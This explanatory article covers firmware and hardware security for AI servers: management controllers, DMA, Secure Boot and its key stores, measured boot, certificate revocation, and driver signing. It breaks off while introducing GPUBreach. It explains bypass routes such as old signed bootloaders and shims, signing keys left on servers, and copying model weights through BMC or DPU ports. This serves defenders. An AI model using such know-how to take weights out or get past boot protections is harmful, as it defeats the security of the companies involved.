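# Hardware and firmware trust for AI infrastructure: signed drivers, verified boot and isolated management networks

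## What runs beneath the operating system of an AI server, and why does it matter?

An AI server is a computer built around several accelerators, which are processors designed for AI computation, most often graphics processing units (GPUs). Companies use these servers to train models and for model serving, which means running trained models to answer users' requests. People who work on an AI server mostly deal with its operating system, usually a version of Linux, and the programs on top of it. But almost every component of the server also has firmware, which is software stored on the component itself that runs before or beneath the operating system. Hardware and firmware trust is the problem of making sure that these lower layers run what their makers intended and that nobody else gains control of them.

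AI companies have a lot to lose because their servers hold model weights and handle everything users type. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training. They are expensive to produce, and anyone who can read them can copy them.

### The parts of one server

This section uses NVIDIA's DGX B300 as its example. According to NVIDIA, it contains eight GPUs with 2.3 terabytes of memory between them, two Intel Xeon main processors with 2 terabytes of system memory, eight network cards that link its GPUs to those in other servers, and two data processing units (DPUs). A DPU is a network card with its own processors. NVIDIA's *Key Components of DGX SuperPOD* explains that it takes over networking, storage and security work from the main processor.

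The baseboard management controller (BMC) starts before any of these. It is a small always-on computer inside the server that can control the server's power, reinstall it and update its firmware. CISA (2023), the US cybersecurity agency, notes that the BMC operates separately from the operating system, even when the machine is shut down. The DGX B300, for example, needs at least three of its twelve power supplies working to boot, and with fewer than three only the BMC is available. Administrators give the BMC commands through IPMI (Intelligent Platform Management Interface), an older protocol, or Redfish, a newer one that uses the same kind of requests as a website.

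Once the main processor has power, it runs firmware that follows the Unified Extensible Firmware Interface (UEFI) standard. This firmware prepares memory and devices, then finds and starts an operating system. On Intel and AMD processors, part of it stays active afterwards in a processor mode whose memory the operating system cannot read. Nearly all independent suppliers of UEFI firmware build on the same open-source code, EDK II, according to Infobae's *Investigadores de Google y Anthropic detectaron falla de seguridad* (2026). A single mistake in that code can therefore reach servers from many manufacturers.

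The kernel, the core of the operating system, comes next and loads the drivers. A driver is operating-system code that runs with the kernel's privilege and lets programs use a device such as a GPU. The GPU also runs its own firmware.

These are only the best-known pieces. NVIDIA's *DGX B300 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.08.1* lists 21 separately versioned entries for this one server in its August 2026 release, including the power supplies, the drives, the chips that route data between components and another management controller for the GPU tray. Updating the components on the motherboard side one at a time takes about an hour and fifty minutes. Each entry is a program that may contain flaws and that someone has to keep up to date.

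### Kernel privilege and direct memory access

A processor runs code at different levels of privilege. An ordinary program can access only the memory that the kernel has assigned to it, while the kernel and its drivers can read and write nearly everything. If two customers' jobs run under one kernel, their isolation depends on that kernel and every driver loaded into it, including GPU drivers, which are large and complicated.

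Devices can also reach system memory through direct memory access (DMA), which lets a GPU, network card or drive read and write it without the main processor handling each byte. AI servers need DMA to work at useful speed, but a device with faulty or malicious firmware can use it to read data it should not. The Linux kernel documentation's *VFIO* identifies DMA as the greatest risk to system integrity among the ways a device interacts with a computer.

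The usual remedy is the input-output memory management unit (IOMMU), hardware that sits between devices and memory. The kernel gives it a table of the addresses that each device may use, and it blocks requests for any others. AMD's *Input-Output Memory Management Unit (IOMMU)* lists blocking unauthorized DMA among the unit's functions. But traffic can bypass the IOMMU when two functions on the same card exchange data internally or when a bridge between devices redirects it. Linux therefore groups devices that it cannot separate from each other and treats each group as the smallest unit it can isolate.

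The IOMMU can also reduce speed, which matters more in AI than in most computing. GPUs and network cards in a cluster pass data directly to one another, and NVIDIA's *GPU troubleshooting* warns that the IOMMU can reroute this traffic through the main processor, with a significant loss of performance. Operators therefore have a legitimate engineering reason to loosen the setting that would contain a compromised device. And because the kernel fills in the IOMMU's tables, the IOMMU offers no protection against an attacker who already controls the kernel.

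### The networks it joins

NVIDIA's standard cluster design, DGX SuperPOD, connects up to 576 of these servers. NVIDIA's *Network Fabrics* describes the networks each server joins, and the table gives a simplified version.

| Network | What it carries | Where it enters the server |
|---|---|---|
| User traffic and in-band management | Users' requests and logins, job scheduling, software downloads | DPUs |
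| Compute | Data that GPUs in different servers exchange while they work on one model | Eight network cards, 800 Gb/s each |
| Storage | Training data, saved models, weights to load | DPUs |
| Management network (out-of-band) | Commands to management controllers, switches and rack power units | BMC port, 1 Gb/s |

"In-band" management is administration through the running operating system, and it shares a network with ordinary users. NVIDIA's *Appendix* on node configurations likewise assigns in-band management and customer traffic to the same DPU in a closely related eight-GPU server. "Out-of-band" management connects to the management controllers and works whether or not an operating system is running. NVIDIA sees no reason for ordinary users to reach the out-of-band network.

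Server designs differ in how strictly they isolate the management network. In the B300 design, it shares physical equipment with other Ethernet traffic, and the switches separate the two in software. For the newer Rubin NVL8 servers, NVIDIA's *Network Fabrics* describes a management path that is physically and logically isolated.

*High-Performance Computing Security* (Guo, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2024), published by the US standards body NIST, similarly divides a scientific supercomputer into zones for access, computing, storage and management. The management zone installs and configures the software on every computing node, of which there may be tens of thousands, so anyone who controls it controls the rest of the cluster.

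### Four harms from below

Security software on a server gets its information from the kernel, such as which files programs open, which connections they make and what sits in memory, so it misses activity that bypasses the kernel. In guidance quoted by Industrial Cyber's *CISA, NSA release information sheet to network defenders on protecting BMCs*, the two US agencies say that anti-malware suites, endpoint detection software and even attestation by a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that can sign a report of what a machine has started, do not help against a compromised management controller. The agencies add that some newer scanning tools can capture the controller's firmware for inspection. Usually, though, security tools cannot see this activity, and the problem differs slightly for each kind of harm.

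An attacker who controls a component beneath the operating system may be able to copy model weights or user data. A server needs weights in readable form to compute with them. They travel from storage, usually through system memory, into GPU memory, and a component that can reach any of these places can read them unless the operator uses confidential computing, which runs a workload in memory that hardware protects from the rest of the machine. *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* describes how NVIDIA's own security researchers got from a management controller into the server's operating system without any user's credentials and found its disk unencrypted. Guo and colleagues warn that a rogue machine that attaches itself to a cluster's shared file system gains complete control of the data there.

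Monitoring software in the operating system may miss such a theft because a DMA read bypasses the kernel, and data sent through the management controller's port never crosses a connection that the operating system can watch. That port is slow, however. At its full rate, it would need about five hours to send the entire 2.3 terabytes in the GPUs' memory, while a 400 Gb/s DPU port would need less than a minute. Someone monitoring the network from outside the server has a fair chance of noticing a five-hour transfer.

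**Altering what a model computes** requires the attacker to write data as well as read it. The US National Security Agency (NSA, 2023) warns that someone who abuses a management controller can manipulate data on any attached storage. That would include a file of model weights on a local drive, but the warning does not cover weights already loaded into a GPU. To change those, an attacker would need control of the driver, the GPU's firmware or a device with access to that memory. An operator can compare the stored file with a known good copy, but this check relies on the drive returning the same bytes to the checking program as to the model. It also misses any change made after loading. A tampered model may run without crashing or reporting an error, so the operator may have no reason to investigate.

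**Disabling hardware.** An attacker can stop a component from starting by erasing or corrupting its firmware. A successful attack could make a system inoperable, perhaps permanently, or force its owner to have the manufacturer reprogram it, according to Regenscheid in NIST's *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines*. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense names motherboards, hard drives and video cards as possible targets. The operating system's logs are of little use afterwards, because they may end just before a restart that never finished. This harm is worse for AI companies because their hardware is concentrated. In a full SuperPOD of B300 servers, one management network reaches the controllers of all 4,608 GPUs, along with the power units in the racks.

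An intruder's changes to a server's firmware can survive a reinstall of the operating system. Administrators who suspect an intrusion commonly wipe the server's drives and reinstall the operating system. But NIST explains that firmware is stored in separate memory chips on the hardware, which keep their contents when the power is off. The new operating system then starts on top of whatever the intruder left in the firmware, and its security tools have no earlier, clean state to compare with. InfoQ's *BMC Vulnerabilities Put Thousands of Servers at Risk of Hardware-Level Compromise* raises this concern about management controllers in particular.

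Press coverage sometimes confuses running code beneath the operating system with keeping it there. In 2026 Alex Matrosov of Anthropic and Dan Holmes of Google found a 16-year-old memory-handling flaw in EDK II, in the code that lets a server start up over a network. An attacker who exploits it can run code before the operating system and its defences load. TechRadar's *Most data centers and servers on the planet could be vulnerable* said that reinstalling the operating system or replacing the drive would not help. Infobae's narrower, more useful account says the flaw lets the attacker's code run once, which may be enough to install something that lasts. A fix exists, but each firmware vendor has to build it into its own products, which could take months.

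### Where an attacker starts

How hard any of this is depends on where the attacker begins, and protections that stop one attacker may be irrelevant to another.

An attacker may be a customer who rents computing time, a program that an intruder has taken over, or code that an AI agent runs. These attackers start above the kernel and have to work downwards, for instance through a flaw in the GPU driver. The exception is a customer who rents the whole machine, with no software layer from the provider between them and the hardware. That customer has kernel privilege from the start, and only the protections on the firmware prevent them from compromising the next customer.

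An attacker on the management network can reach management controllers directly, without going through the operating system. An intruder could get onto that network by using an administrator's stolen laptop or breaking into a switch. To get into a controller, the attacker then needs either a password or a flaw in its login. *Lights Out* (todb, 2026), published by the security company runZero, disclosed critical flaws in the IPMI code of OpenBMC, a widely used open-source firmware for these controllers, including one kind that bypasses the login.

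Someone with physical or supply-chain access can rewrite a memory chip or swap a part in the factory, in transit, in a repair shop or in the data centre. In the DGX B300, the management controller sits on a replaceable module, which makes it easier for technicians to swap, and presumably also for anyone posing as a technician.

Real attacks may cross these lines. To exploit the EDK II flaw, for example, an attacker must be on a network whose traffic reaches the server as it boots, and NVIDIA's design uses the in-band network to provision servers. A process on one machine might therefore be able to attack a neighbouring server while it boots.

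### Hashes, signatures and roots of trust

Most defences against these attackers either check software before it runs or record what ran. Both need a reliable way to identify a file, such as a hash. A hash is a fixed-length number that a computer calculates from a file of any length, and changing a single bit of the file gives a completely different hash. The common SHA-256 method produces a 256-bit number, so forging a second file with the same hash by trial and error would take on the order of 2^256 attempts, which is infeasible. Two files with the same hash are therefore, for practical purposes, identical.

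A hash does not show where a file came from, so manufacturers also sign their drivers using a pair of mathematically linked keys. They keep the private key secret but can share the public key with anyone and build it into every server they sell, because nobody can feasibly work out the private key from it. To sign a driver, the manufacturer calculates the driver's hash and combines it with the private key to produce a digital signature. A server with the public key recalculates the hash and checks that the signature matches the hash and the public key. The check fails if anyone has altered the driver since it was signed or signed it with a different private key.

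A valid signature shows only that someone who had the private key signed exactly these bytes. The bytes may still contain a serious flaw, and the signer may have stolen the key.

If the kernel checks the driver, something has to check the kernel. Verified boot extends these checks back towards the moment the power comes on by having each stage of start-up check the signature of the next. No earlier stage can check the first component, so everyone has to assume that it behaves correctly. Engineers call this component the root of trust. It may be a separate security chip or code fixed permanently into a processor. It should be impossible to change over a network, but an attacker with physical access might get around this protection by replacing the chip.

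## How does verified boot work on the server's main processor?

An Intel or AMD server's root of trust for start-up has to sit outside the UEFI firmware, because an attacker who can rewrite that firmware can delete any check it contains. With Intel's Boot Guard, the processor runs a small program signed by Intel before any UEFI firmware runs. This program checks the first part of the firmware against a key. The server's manufacturer chooses the key and permanently burns its hash into the hardware. AMD processors contain a small security processor that does a similar job. Each feature protects a server only if the manufacturer turned it on.

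From there, UEFI Secure Boot extends the checks to the operating system.

### From power-on to kernel

NSA's *Guidance for Managing UEFI Secure Boot* (2025) divides start-up into six phases:

1. The firmware sets up basic hardware.
2. It starts Secure Boot and begins comparing boot software with its lists of allowed and revoked code.
3. It starts the storage, graphics and network devices. Many cards carry boot code of their own, known as an option ROM, which runs on the main processor and therefore needs checking too.
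4. It chooses where to boot from.
5. It checks and runs the bootloader, a small program that finds and loads the kernel.
6. The bootloader checks the kernel and starts it.

The firmware checks the boot software up to and including the bootloader. After that, each piece of software has to check the next, and the firmware cannot detect if one of them fails to do so.

Linux splits the bootloader into two parts. Nearly every server accepts code signed by Microsoft, but Microsoft cannot practically sign every new bootloader from every Linux distribution, so it signs a small first-stage bootloader called a shim. ESET's *Forgotten UEFI shims undermining Secure Boot* explains that each distribution puts its own certificate, a public key with a statement of who owns it, inside its shim before Microsoft signs it. The firmware checks the shim against Microsoft's certificate. The shim checks the main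 bootloader, usually GRUB, against the distribution's certificate, and GRUB checks the kernel in the same way. Red Hat or Ubuntu can then release a new kernel without needing Microsoft to sign it. The kernel may also check the code it loads. With Secure Boot on, Fedora's kernel accepts only signed modules, which include drivers, according to Fedora Magazine's *What you need to know about the Microsoft Secure Boot certificate expiration* (2026).

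A failed check does not always stop the server. The firmware refuses to run the code that failed, but continues starting the server if it can do so without that code. For example, a server that blocks the boot code of one storage controller can still start from a drive on another. The NSA also warns that firmware in fast boot mode may not check components that it uses often or that have not changed. AI servers restart rarely, so their operators have little reason to skip checks for a faster start.

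### The four key stores

The firmware keeps the rules for Secure Boot in four stores, which survive when the power is off.

| Store | What it usually holds | What it controls | Whose signature can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform key (PK) | One certificate, from the server's manufacturer | Changes to the key exchange keys | The platform key's holder |
| Key exchange keys (KEK) | Certificates from the manufacturer and Microsoft | Changes to the two lists below | The platform key's holder |
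| Allowed list (db) | Certificates and hashes | Which code may run | Holders of a key exchange key or the platform key |
| Revoked list (dbx) | Mostly hashes, occasionally certificates | Which code may not run | Holders of a key exchange key or the platform key |

Before the firmware runs a file, it calculates the file's hash and checks the revoked list for that hash and for the certificate behind the file's signature. If it finds either, it blocks the file. Otherwise it searches the allowed list in the same way and runs the file only if it finds a match. The revoked list takes precedence if an entry appears in both, as Microsoft's *Secure Boot* notes. The platform key and the key exchange keys only determine who can edit the lists.

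A hash entry covers one exact file, while a certificate entry covers every file signed under that certificate, including old versions that developers have since replaced. This difference explains most of the failures described below.

Operators cannot assume that Secure Boot is on. The NSA warns that some machines, particularly custom-built ones, ship with it disabled. Someone who controls the management controller may also be able to turn it off later. Microsoft says that every machine in its Azure cloud leaves the factory with Secure Boot enabled, and that its tools check during construction that it is still on.

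### Measured boot

Secure Boot can accept many different bootloaders and kernels, but only measured boot keeps a record of which ones a server started. *Towards Quantum-Resistant Trusted Computing* (D'Onghia and Lioy, 2026) explains that secure boot stops code that fails a check, while measured boot records a hash of each stage before that stage runs, without blocking any of them. A server can use both.

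The hashes go into the TPM, in special registers called platform configuration registers (PCRs). Software cannot write a chosen value into the registers used for start-up. It can only "extend" them, which means that the TPM combines the register's current value with the new hash:

new value = H(old value || H(next stage))

H is a hash function such as SHA-256, and || means joining two values end to end. The register starts at zero when the server restarts. With firmware F, bootloader B and kernel K, it goes through three values:

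- V1 = H(0 || H(F))
- V2 = H(V1 || H(B))
- V3 = H(V2 || H(K))

Real hashes are too long to follow by hand, so suppose each stage has a two-digit hash, and the outer H multiplies the old value by 10, adds the stage's hash and keeps the remainder after division by 97. If the firmware's hash is 12, the bootloader's is 45 and the kernel's is 83, the first value is 12. The second is the remainder of 12 × 10 + 45 = 165, which is 68, and the third is the remainder of 68 × 10 + 83 = 763, which is 84.

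| Hashes in the order they run | V1 | V2 | V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original: 12, 45, 83 | 12 | 68 | 84 |
| Altered bootloader: 12, 46, 83 | 12 | 69 | 94 |
| Last two stages swapped: 12, 83, 45 | 12 | 9 | 38 |

Changing the bootloader changes the final value even if the kernel stays the same. Swapping two stages also changes it, because each value is calculated using the previous one.

An attacker could easily cheat this toy version by loading the altered bootloader and then a kernel whose hash is 73, which would bring the final value back to 84. With SHA-256, finding such a kernel is infeasible. A malicious bootloader can't hide its own hash either, because the previous stage sent that hash to the TPM before the bootloader started. All of this depends on the first stage that takes a measurement, so D'Onghia and Lioy place that stage in memory that nobody can change.

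The final value doesn't show which hashes produced it, so the server also keeps a log of every hash it recorded. Anyone with the log can repeat the calculation and compare the result with the register. If someone has edited the log, the two will not match.

A server can use its own measurements locally. Disk encryption software can set the TPM to release the disk's key only if certain registers hold the expected values, so a server that starts with different software cannot unlock its drive. Another machine can check the measurements only through attestation, which a later section covers.

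The NSA says that PCR 7 records the contents of the four key stores and which certificate the firmware used to accept the boot code. The hash of that code goes into other registers. If an attacker replaces a bootloader with an older, flawed version signed under the same certificate, PCR 7 stays the same, so a check of that register alone would miss the change. The agency adds that some administrators mistakenly take disk encryption or TPM attestation as a sign that Secure Boot is on, although both work without it.

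### What a successful boot guarantees

If every check runs properly, Secure Boot guarantees that each stage was signed with an accepted private key and did not change before it loaded. For the few files that the allowed list identifies by hash, it guarantees that the file is exactly the listed one. Like any signature check, it does not protect against a stolen key or a flaw in the signed code. Microsoft's signing process includes quality and safety tests, but flawed components have passed through it in the past few years.

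Secure Boot also checks code only when it loads. If an attacker exploits a kernel flaw an hour after start-up and changes the kernel in memory, Secure Boot does not detect the change. It does not check the kernel again until the next restart, which may be weeks away on an AI server.

Verified boot can also leave configuration unchecked. On a typical Linux server, the kernel's signature does not cover the options that the bootloader passes to it, and one of those options can turn off the IOMMU, which limits the memory that devices can reach. Distributions can fix this by packaging the kernel and its options into one signed file. In the BootHole flaw, which researchers disclosed in 2020, a malformed GRUB configuration file could even make GRUB run an attacker's code, although GRUB itself had a valid signature.

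The chain ends with the operating system. Secure Boot does not check the model weights or most of the software that serves the model, because they load later, so a server that passes every boot check can still load altered weights. Operators need a separate check, such as signing the weights and verifying the signature before loading them. Linux also includes the Integrity Measurement Architecture, which can hash files as programs open them and record the hashes in the TPM. The administrator has to configure which files it covers, and hashing hundreds of gigabytes of weights takes time.

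### Signed components with known flaws

An attacker can get past Secure Boot without forging a signature by copying onto the server an old boot component that has a valid signature and a known flaw. The firmware accepts the component, and the flaw lets the attacker run unsigned code before the kernel starts. Malware that runs at this stage is called a bootkit. According to CERT/CC's *Vendor-signed UEFI applications found vulnerable to Secure Boot bypass* (2026), an attacker needs administrator privileges or physical access to abuse the components it lists. The technique is therefore mainly useful to intruders who are already on a machine and want to stay there undetected. It would also help a customer who rents a whole server to attack the next customer who rents it.

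BlackLotus is the best-known case. It went on sale on criminal forums in October 2022 for $5,000, according to ilsoftware.it's *Windows aggiornato ma ancora vulnerabile*. It exploited Baton Drop, a flaw in the Windows boot manager that Microsoft had fixed in January 2022. The fix did not stop BlackLotus because the old boot manager's signature was still valid, so the malware could install its own copy. In March 2023 the security company ESET showed that it worked on Windows 11 with Secure Boot enabled. Infected machines still reported that Secure Boot was active and enforcing its rules, so an operator who relied on that report would have missed the infection.

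These flaws can affect Linux servers too, because the firmware checks the certificate regardless of which operating system is installed. In 2024 ESET found a flaw, CVE-2024-7344, in a program that came with several system recovery products. Microsoft had signed the program with its certificate for third-party boot software, which it also used to sign Linux shims. An attacker could therefore use the program on almost any machine that could start Linux with Secure Boot on, even if the machine had never had the recovery software installed.

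Alex Matrosov and Fabio Pagani, then both at the firmware security company Binarly, tried to measure how many such components exist. For *Signed and Dangerous* (2025), they collected more than 10 million UEFI modules and checked which would run on 4,000 recent firmware images from most major manufacturers. The average image accepted about 1,500 modules, and some accepted more than 4,000. These figures are minimums, since the collection is unlikely to contain every signed module. A flaw in just one module may be enough to defeat Secure Boot on any machine that accepts it.

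Matrosov and Pagani then scanned the accepted modules. They found a flaw, CVE-2025-3052, in a module signed with Microsoft's third-party certificate, and Microsoft revoked 14 modules as a result. They also found 30 UEFI shells that hundreds of device models or firmware versions accepted. A UEFI shell is a command line for running diagnostics before the operating system starts. Even without a bug, some of its ordinary commands can change memory, including the memory that Secure Boot relies on. UEFI code also lacks many defences standard in other software. Only 0.12% of the 2.3 million modules Matrosov and Pagani analyzed had stack canaries, which detect a common kind of memory overwrite.

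In June 2026, CERT/CC listed 12 more applications, mostly UEFI shells, signed by or for companies such as Acer, ASUS, AMD and Gigabyte. Each works only on machines whose allowed list includes that company's certificate, which limits the damage. The server maker Supermicro said the problem did not apply to its products.

The 11 old shims that ESET reported the same year were more serious for servers because Microsoft had signed them. One came from Red Hat Enterprise Linux 7.2 and another from software for Finnish school examinations. Each shim also accepts other bootloaders signed by its maker. These number from fewer than ten to nearly a hundred per shim, some date from 2013, and an attacker can choose whichever has the most convenient flaw.

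A campaign in 2026 showed that attackers still use the flaw behind BlackLotus. The security company Kaspersky found a similar bootkit, BlackX, at diplomatic organizations in Tajikistan, Uzbekistan and Turkmenistan. The victims had installed Microsoft's updates but had not revoked the old certificate by hand, which most administrators also had to do, according to UA.News' *BlackX bootkit bypassed Secure Boot on fully updated Windows*, a summary of a report by Ars Technica. BlackX sits in the drive's boot partition, so it can survive a reinstall of Windows that leaves this partition alone. Unlike malware in firmware, it does not survive a complete wipe of the drive.

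### Why revocation is slow

After a developer fixes a flawed boot component, someone still has to get the old version onto the revoked list of every machine that would run it. ESET reported CVE-2024-7344 in June 2024, and Microsoft revoked the affected programs on January 14, 2025. Revoking the 11 shims took almost four months, from February 16 to June 9, 2026, after a three-week postponement. The January and June dates mark only the release of the new lists, which each operator then has to install.

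Revoking too much can stop machines from starting. Microsoft could have responded to BlackLotus by revoking the 2011 certificate behind every old Windows boot manager, but this would also have blocked installation discs, recovery drives and any machine that had not yet switched to a newly signed boot manager. Microsoft instead introduced a replacement certificate in 2023 and a way to revoke the old one in 2024, and left most administrators to decide when to revoke it. This was a reasonable way to avoid mass outages, but it is also why BlackX worked.

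The revoked list can also run out of space. Firmware typically sets aside 32 kilobytes for it, enough for fewer than 700 hashes. ESET quotes the developers of Red Hat's bootloader, who calculated that the response to BootHole alone added three certificates and 150 hashes and used about a third of the space. The NSA says that after BlackLotus, the hashes that needed revoking would not fit on many devices.

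Developers responded by revoking versions instead of individual files. Under Secure Boot Advanced Targeting (SBAT), each component has a generation number, which its developers raise when they release a security fix. The shim keeps a minimum number for each component and refuses to load anything lower, so a single number can block every flawed copy of GRUB. Microsoft added a similar system to the Windows boot manager in 2024.

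The shim enforces SBAT, but shims older than version 15.3 do not support it. An attacker can therefore use an old shim to load a GRUB that SBAT has revoked. SBAT works only if the revoked list blocks every old shim by its hash or certificate. Nobody has a complete list of old shims, because public review of shims began only in 2017.

Operators can reduce their dependence on revocation by shortening the allowed list. The NSA notes that some Linux machines don't need the certificate for Windows boot managers. Removing it would block the boot managers that BlackLotus and BlackX use. Matrosov and Pagani go further and recommend custom certificates where Secure Boot is critical. A company that signs its own bootloader and kernel could rule out most of the 1,500 modules. The NSA warns that such customization is hard to set up and maintain. AI companies may find it easier than most because they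 often run thousands of nearly identical servers, but a mistake would also affect all of those servers.

### The 2026 certificate expiry

Microsoft's original Secure Boot certificates date from 2011 and expired in 2026. Microsoft's *Windows Secure Boot certificate expiration and CA updates* (2025) lists expiry dates of June 24 for the key exchange certificate, June 27 for the certificate used to sign Linux shims and other third-party boot code, and October 19 for the one used to sign the Windows bootloader.

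Servers still start after the expiry, because firmware ignores the expiry date when it checks a signature. Microsoft can no longer sign new software with an expired certificate, but everything it signed earlier still runs. Red Hat told customers in *Secure Boot certificate changes in 2026* (2026) that systems that started before the deadline would continue to start afterwards. For the same reason, old, flawed components also still run, and an operator who wants to block them has to revoke them.

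A server without the 2023 replacement certificates cannot run new boot software that carries only the new signature. Microsoft says such a server also can no longer receive updates to the revocation list, so it remains exposed to every flawed component discovered from then on. Microsoft could not complete the change alone, because adding its new key exchange certificate requires a signature from the holder of the platform key, normally the server's manufacturer.

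According to Microsoft's *Prepare your servers for Secure Boot certificate updates* (2026), Windows PCs can get the new certificates through a gradual automatic rollout, but administrators of Windows Server have to start the update themselves. Almost all server models released in 2025 already had the new certificates. Dell planned firmware updates for its 14th to 16th generations of servers, while its 17th generation included the certificates from the start. For Linux, Red Hat announced in *Secure Boot Certificate Changes in 2026* a shim with both old and new signatures, so it runs on machines that have either certificate.

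Add-in cards were easier to overlook. NVIDIA (2025) announced that the October 2025 firmware for its ConnectX-6 Dx network cards would be the last with the 2011 signature, and that releases from February 2026 would carry only the 2023 one. If an operator installs one of these later releases on a card in a server that lacks the 2023 certificate, Secure Boot may block the card's option ROM. The server could then be unable to boot from the network through that card, which is how many clusters install their operating systems. Operators therefore need to update the server's certificates before the card's firmware.

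Microsoft's new certificates also separate bootloaders from option ROMs, which the old third-party certificate covered together. Under the old certificate, a server that needed the boot code in its network card's option ROM also had to accept every Linux shim that Microsoft had signed. An operator with a custom bootloader can now accept the cards' boot code without accepting the shims, once all of its cards carry the new signature.

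### Protect, detect, recover

Secure Boot can block damaged or malicious code from running, but it cannot repair that code. If the blocked code is essential, the server does not start, so an attacker could disable a fleet by corrupting essential boot code on its servers.

NIST SP 800-193, the guidelines by Regenscheid that the previous section introduced, therefore gives firmware three duties:

- **Protect:** only authentic, authorized updates can change the firmware, and an attacker cannot bypass this rule or install an older version with a known weakness.
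- **Detect:** the device can tell when its firmware or important settings have become corrupted.
- **Recover:** the device can return to a sound state, for example from a backup copy in separate storage.

Under the guidelines, a machine is "resilient" only if every device it needs to start and operate meets all three. This standard is demanding for an AI server with 21 separately versioned firmware entries, because one essential component that cannot recover may leave the whole machine unusable. A simple device can rely on a more capable one to restore its firmware, provided that the more capable device meets the guidelines itself. On the main processor, according to *Signed Recovery*, part of a guide to the open-source EDK II code, signed updates provide protection, Boot Guard and further checks provide detection, and EDK II can restore the firmware from a signed recovery image.

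Recovery matters more as a fleet grows. Suppose an attack corrupts the firmware of all 576 servers in a full SuperPOD. If one technician needs half an hour to repair each server by hand, the repairs would take 288 hours, or about seven working weeks. Servers that can restore themselves can all do so at the same time. Regenscheid notes that full automation allows faster recovery after a mass attack.

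Automatic recovery has risks. The backup may contain the same flaw the attacker used, in which case the attacker can corrupt the server again. Updating the backup whenever the main firmware gets a security fix reduces this risk, but a faulty update could then damage both copies. Restoring the firmware may also erase evidence of how the attack worked, so Regenscheid recommends that devices keep a copy of the attacked version where practical. For this reason, some administrators prefer to start recovery by hand. For a large fleet, a sensible compromise may be to hold back a few servers for investigation and let the rest recover automatically.

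## What does a signature on a GPU driver guarantee?

Once the boot checks accept the kernel, the kernel can check each driver's signature before loading it. A valid signature shows whose key signed the driver and that nobody has changed it since, but not that it is free of flaws. In 2026, researchers took over a computer through flaws in NVIDIA's genuine driver.

### How Linux decides whether to load a driver

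Most Linux drivers, including NVIDIA's, are modules, pieces of kernel code that an administrator can load while the system is running. The kernel checks the signature at the end of a module's file against its own set of public keys. Whoever built the kernel included some of these keys, and the server's owner can add more.

If the signature check fails, the kernel's settings determine whether the module loads. A permissive kernel loads it and marks itself as "tainted", which mainly helps developers who later investigate a crash. A kernel that enforces signatures does not load it.

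Only root, the Linux administrator account, can load kernel modules, so the signature check mainly constrains intruders who already have root. It does little to keep model weights secret from them, because root can usually read the weights file and the memory of the program that serves the model. But the check makes it harder for them to hide inside the kernel, where they could disable security software without leaving much trace.

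Root has other ways to change a running kernel, such as writing directly to physical memory or replacing the kernel without a full restart. Lockdown mode, part of Linux since 2019, blocks many of these methods and also makes the kernel reject unsigned modules. Its "integrity" level blocks changes to the kernel, and its "confidentiality" level also blocks attempts to read the kernel's memory.

Both module signing and lockdown depend on Secure Boot. Without it, an intruder with root can restart the server with a modified kernel that skips the checks. Distributions such as Ubuntu and Fedora therefore turn lockdown on automatically when a machine starts with Secure Boot. Some administrators disable Secure Boot because it blocks their GPU driver, and they also lose the automatic lockdown.

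### Who signs NVIDIA's driver

Linux developers often change the kernel's internal interfaces, so a module compiled for one kernel usually won't load into another. Someone has to compile and sign NVIDIA's driver for each kernel version. Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu, for example, offers prebuilt modules with its own signature, which Ubuntu's kernel accepts without extra work.

Many sites build the driver themselves, perhaps because they run a modified kernel or need a driver version that their distribution does not offer. The tool DKMS can rebuild it automatically after every kernel update. A site that builds its own driver has to create a key pair, sign the module with the private key and enrol the public key as a machine owner key (MOK) in a list that the shim manages.

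To enrol a key, an administrator makes a request from Linux, restarts the server and confirms the request in a small program that runs before the kernel. Malware with root access can make the request but normally cannot confirm it, because that requires keyboard input during the restart. In a data centre, administrators often confirm requests through the management controller's remote console, so an attacker who controls the controller might be able to confirm a key too.

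To rebuild drivers automatically, DKMS typically keeps the private signing key on the same server, in a file that only root can read. An intruder with root can use the key to sign any module the kernel will then accept, so signing does little against the attackers it is meant to stop. It is safer to build and sign the driver on a separate machine and send only the finished module to the servers. This suits AI companies, which often run the same kernel on thousands of servers and need to build each driver only once.

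The signer of a GPU driver often did not write it. A signature from Canonical or from the site's own key shows who approved the module, but the site still has to trust that the signer started from NVIDIA's real code. NVIDIA has published the source code of its Linux kernel modules since 2022, so a site can at least inspect what it signs. The firmware that the driver passes to the GPU is a separate file, which the GPU checks itself.

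### Old drivers with valid signatures

Windows relies more on a single signer. Since 2016 it has generally required Microsoft's own signature on new kernel drivers when Secure Boot is on. Few large AI clusters run Windows, but employees with access to model weights may use it on their laptops.

Microsoft's signature remains valid after someone finds a flaw in the driver. An attacker with administrator rights can therefore install an old signed driver and use its known flaw to gain control of the kernel, which security researchers call a "bring your own vulnerable driver" attack. The computer does not need to contain the device that the driver controls. In 2021, the North Korean hacking group Lazarus used a signed Dell driver to switch off security monitoring on a victim's computer, although Dell had already released a fix. BlackLotus, the bootkit described above, also relied on signed software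 whose signature remained valid after a flaw was found, but it did so one stage earlier in start-up.

Microsoft maintains a blocklist of vulnerable drivers and has turned it on by default since the 2022 update of Windows 11. But the blocklist only covers flaws that have been found and reported, and each computer has to receive each updated list. Microsoft also leaves out some drivers with known flaws because blocking them could stop people's devices from working, the same trade-off that slows the revocation of bootloaders.

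Loading an old, flawed driver is harder on Linux than on Windows, because the driver has to match the running kernel. Many distributions also create a new key for each kernel, sign the modules that come with it, and then discard the private key. Drivers that a site builds itself are less protected. If the site signs every version with one long-lived key, the kernel will accept any old version that is still compatible with it. An intruder may also be able to restart the server with an older signed kernel and the flawed driver that came with it. Linux has no widely used equivalent of Microsoft's driver blocklist.

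The guarantee depends on the signer still controlling the private key. In 2022 intruders stole two of NVIDIA's signing certificates, and other attackers used them to sign malware.

### GPUBreach: taking over a computer through the genuine driver

An attacker does not need to bring a vulnerable driver if the current one has exploitable flaws. Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *GPUBreach* on an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a workstation graphics card that some cloud companies also rent out. Their program had no special privileges and could run ordinary computations on the GPU, as any customer's program can.

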